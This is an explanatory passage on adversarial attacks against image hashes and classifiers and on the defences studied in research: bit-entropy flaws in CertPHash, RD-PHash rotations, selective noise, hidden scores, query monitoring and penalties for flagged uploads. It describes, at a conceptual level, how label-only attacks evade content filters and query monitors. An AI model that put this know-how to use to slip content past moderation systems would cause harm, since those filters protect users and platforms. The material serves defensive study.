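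### Do guarantees make unrelated pictures match?

A high AUC doesn't guarantee few false matches, because AUC depends only on the order of the distances. It can stay high even if all codes move closer together and unrelated pictures fall within the matching threshold.

This seems to have happened when CertPHash reproduced PDQ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*RD-PHash*) measured the entropy of each bit over 1,000 photographs. The entropy is 1 if a bit takes both values equally often, and 0 if it never changes. Ordinary PDQ averaged 1.00, while two versions of CertPHash averaged 0.50 and 0.43. If all the bits are equally lopsided, an entropy of 0.43 means that each takes its rarer value about 9% of the time. Two unrelated 256-bit codes would then differ on about 41 bits instead of 128.

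The DualShield tests counted two hashes as a match if up to 20% of their bits differed, or 51 of 256. At that threshold, the PDQ version of CertPHash matched every unrelated pair, and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of them. At the PhotoDNA version's rate, a harmless picture would match about 5,900 entries on a list of 100,000. Sun's team used one threshold for all eight hashes, and a stricter one might have suited these two better. Three researchers worked on both DualShield and RD-PHash, which compete with CertPHash, so the two sets of measurements aren't fully independent.

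RD-PHash needs no training. It protects hashes based on the discrete cosine transform, such as pHash and PDQ, in which a few wave patterns are strong and most are weak. The strengths of the weak patterns are close to the threshold that determines their bits, so those bits are easy to flip. RD-PHash applies a fixed random rotation to the list of strengths before computing the bits. For example, if the threshold is 0 and two strengths are 5 and 0.1, a change of 0.1 flips the second bit. Rotating them by 45° gives 3.6 and 3.5 (ignoring signs), so flipping either bit takes a change of about 3.5.

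Jiang and colleagues report that the rotation reduced the number of bits an attack could flip by up to 71% and left the entropy almost unchanged. It is less likely to help against blending, because a typical second photograph also contains little of the weak patterns, so a faint blend changes them only slightly. In the toy model, the rotation does not change the similarity curve.

Adversarial training is another option for hashes. *DINOHash* uses it on features from Meta's DINOv2, but white-box attacks in the DualShield tests still evaded the undefended hash every time.

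### Noise where a classifier is unsure

For classifiers, adversarial training protects against more kinds of attack than any other defence discussed here. It moves the decision boundaries away from pictures, so it helps whether the attacker has gradients or only labels. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the operator has to retrain the network.

Many defences that need less computation alter each picture before classifying it, for example by adding noise, cropping it at random or compressing it. Close to a boundary, random noise makes the label unpredictable, so bisection and estimates of the normal vector become less reliable. But noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

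In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) lessen this drawback by altering only pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence. At a boundary, two labels have equal probability, so neither can have more than 50%. An attacker who blends a cat into a bird to find the boundary must therefore pass through a region of low confidence. Most genuine pictures get a confident label, so they don't trigger the defence.

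On CIFAR-10, adding moderate noise to every picture reduced accuracy from 95% to 82%, and PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed for noisy answers, failed on 71% of pictures. When Zimmer and colleagues added the noise only if the classifier's confidence was below 80%, accuracy was 94% and the attack failed on 59%.

They also compared defences that kept accuracy at about 91%:

| Defence | PopSkipJump failed | SurFree failed |
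|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83% | 76% |
| Cropping or compression, every picture | 37% | 73% |
| Cropping or compression, unsure pictures only | 43% | 84% |

The last two rows show random cropping against PopSkipJump and JPEG compression against SurFree. PopSkipJump can average out random answers by repeating queries, which may be why training protects against it so much better than random cropping does.

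Each attack figure comes from only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is up to ten percentage points, and small differences between settings mean little. Some results vary more than this margin explains. With one JPEG setting on CIFAR-100, SurFree's failure rate went from 47% to 90% and back to 51% as the confidence threshold rose from 60% to 70% and then to 80%.

The defence also works only if the attacker has to search near the boundary. An adversarial example made on a surrogate network might get a confident wrong label on the first attempt, and then the service would never add noise.

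### Hiding answers and watching queries

Withholding scores takes the operator almost no effort, but honest users lose a measure of how far to trust each label. It slows attackers only modestly, because they can find a boundary by bisection using labels alone. It also complements selective noise, since an attacker who could see the confidence could try to avoid the region where the noise starts.

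If a hash service returns only "match" or "no match" instead of the full code, the attacker can't see the gradual change in similarity that guides the search for near-collisions, because most faint blends of a listed picture would get the same answer as the original. This defence works only if the hash runs on the service's own servers.

Services can also look for the long series of similar pictures that label-only attacks produce. A monitor keeps a fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints are alike. This requires the service to store information about its users' pictures, and someone who uploads a burst of photographs of the same scene may cause a false alarm. Published attacks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, have defeated this kind of monitoring.

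### When a flagged query costs more

Researchers usually compare label-only attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is misleading for a system that filters out forbidden content. An upload that the filter accepts costs the attacker very little, while one that it flags can lead to a suspended account. They express the cost of an attack as

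$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one.

They counted both kinds of query in attacks on ResNet-50, treating the picture's original label as the forbidden one. The figures are medians. The first three attacks had to reach an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, and RayS a maximum change of eight levels:

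| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |

Shares of about half are to be expected from attacks that take random steps around a nearly flat boundary, because half the steps land on each side. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, flagged queries make up more than 99% of the cost of every attack in the table.

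Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones, but some attacks need far more extra queries than others. A modified RayS needed 103 flagged queries instead of 244, with two to three times as many unflagged ones, so its total hardly changed. HopSkipJump needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to reduce flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. In their test on a commercial detector of sexual content, the modified RayS needed 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

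Penalties for flagged uploads can therefore stop an attack that a limit on total queries would allow. A service that suspended accounts after 30 flagged uploads would stop even the modified RayS before it finished, unless the attacker had several accounts. But the same rule would suspend innocent users with large photo libraries if the matching threshold were loose. Penalties also can't deter someone who can test altered pictures on their own device before uploading one.
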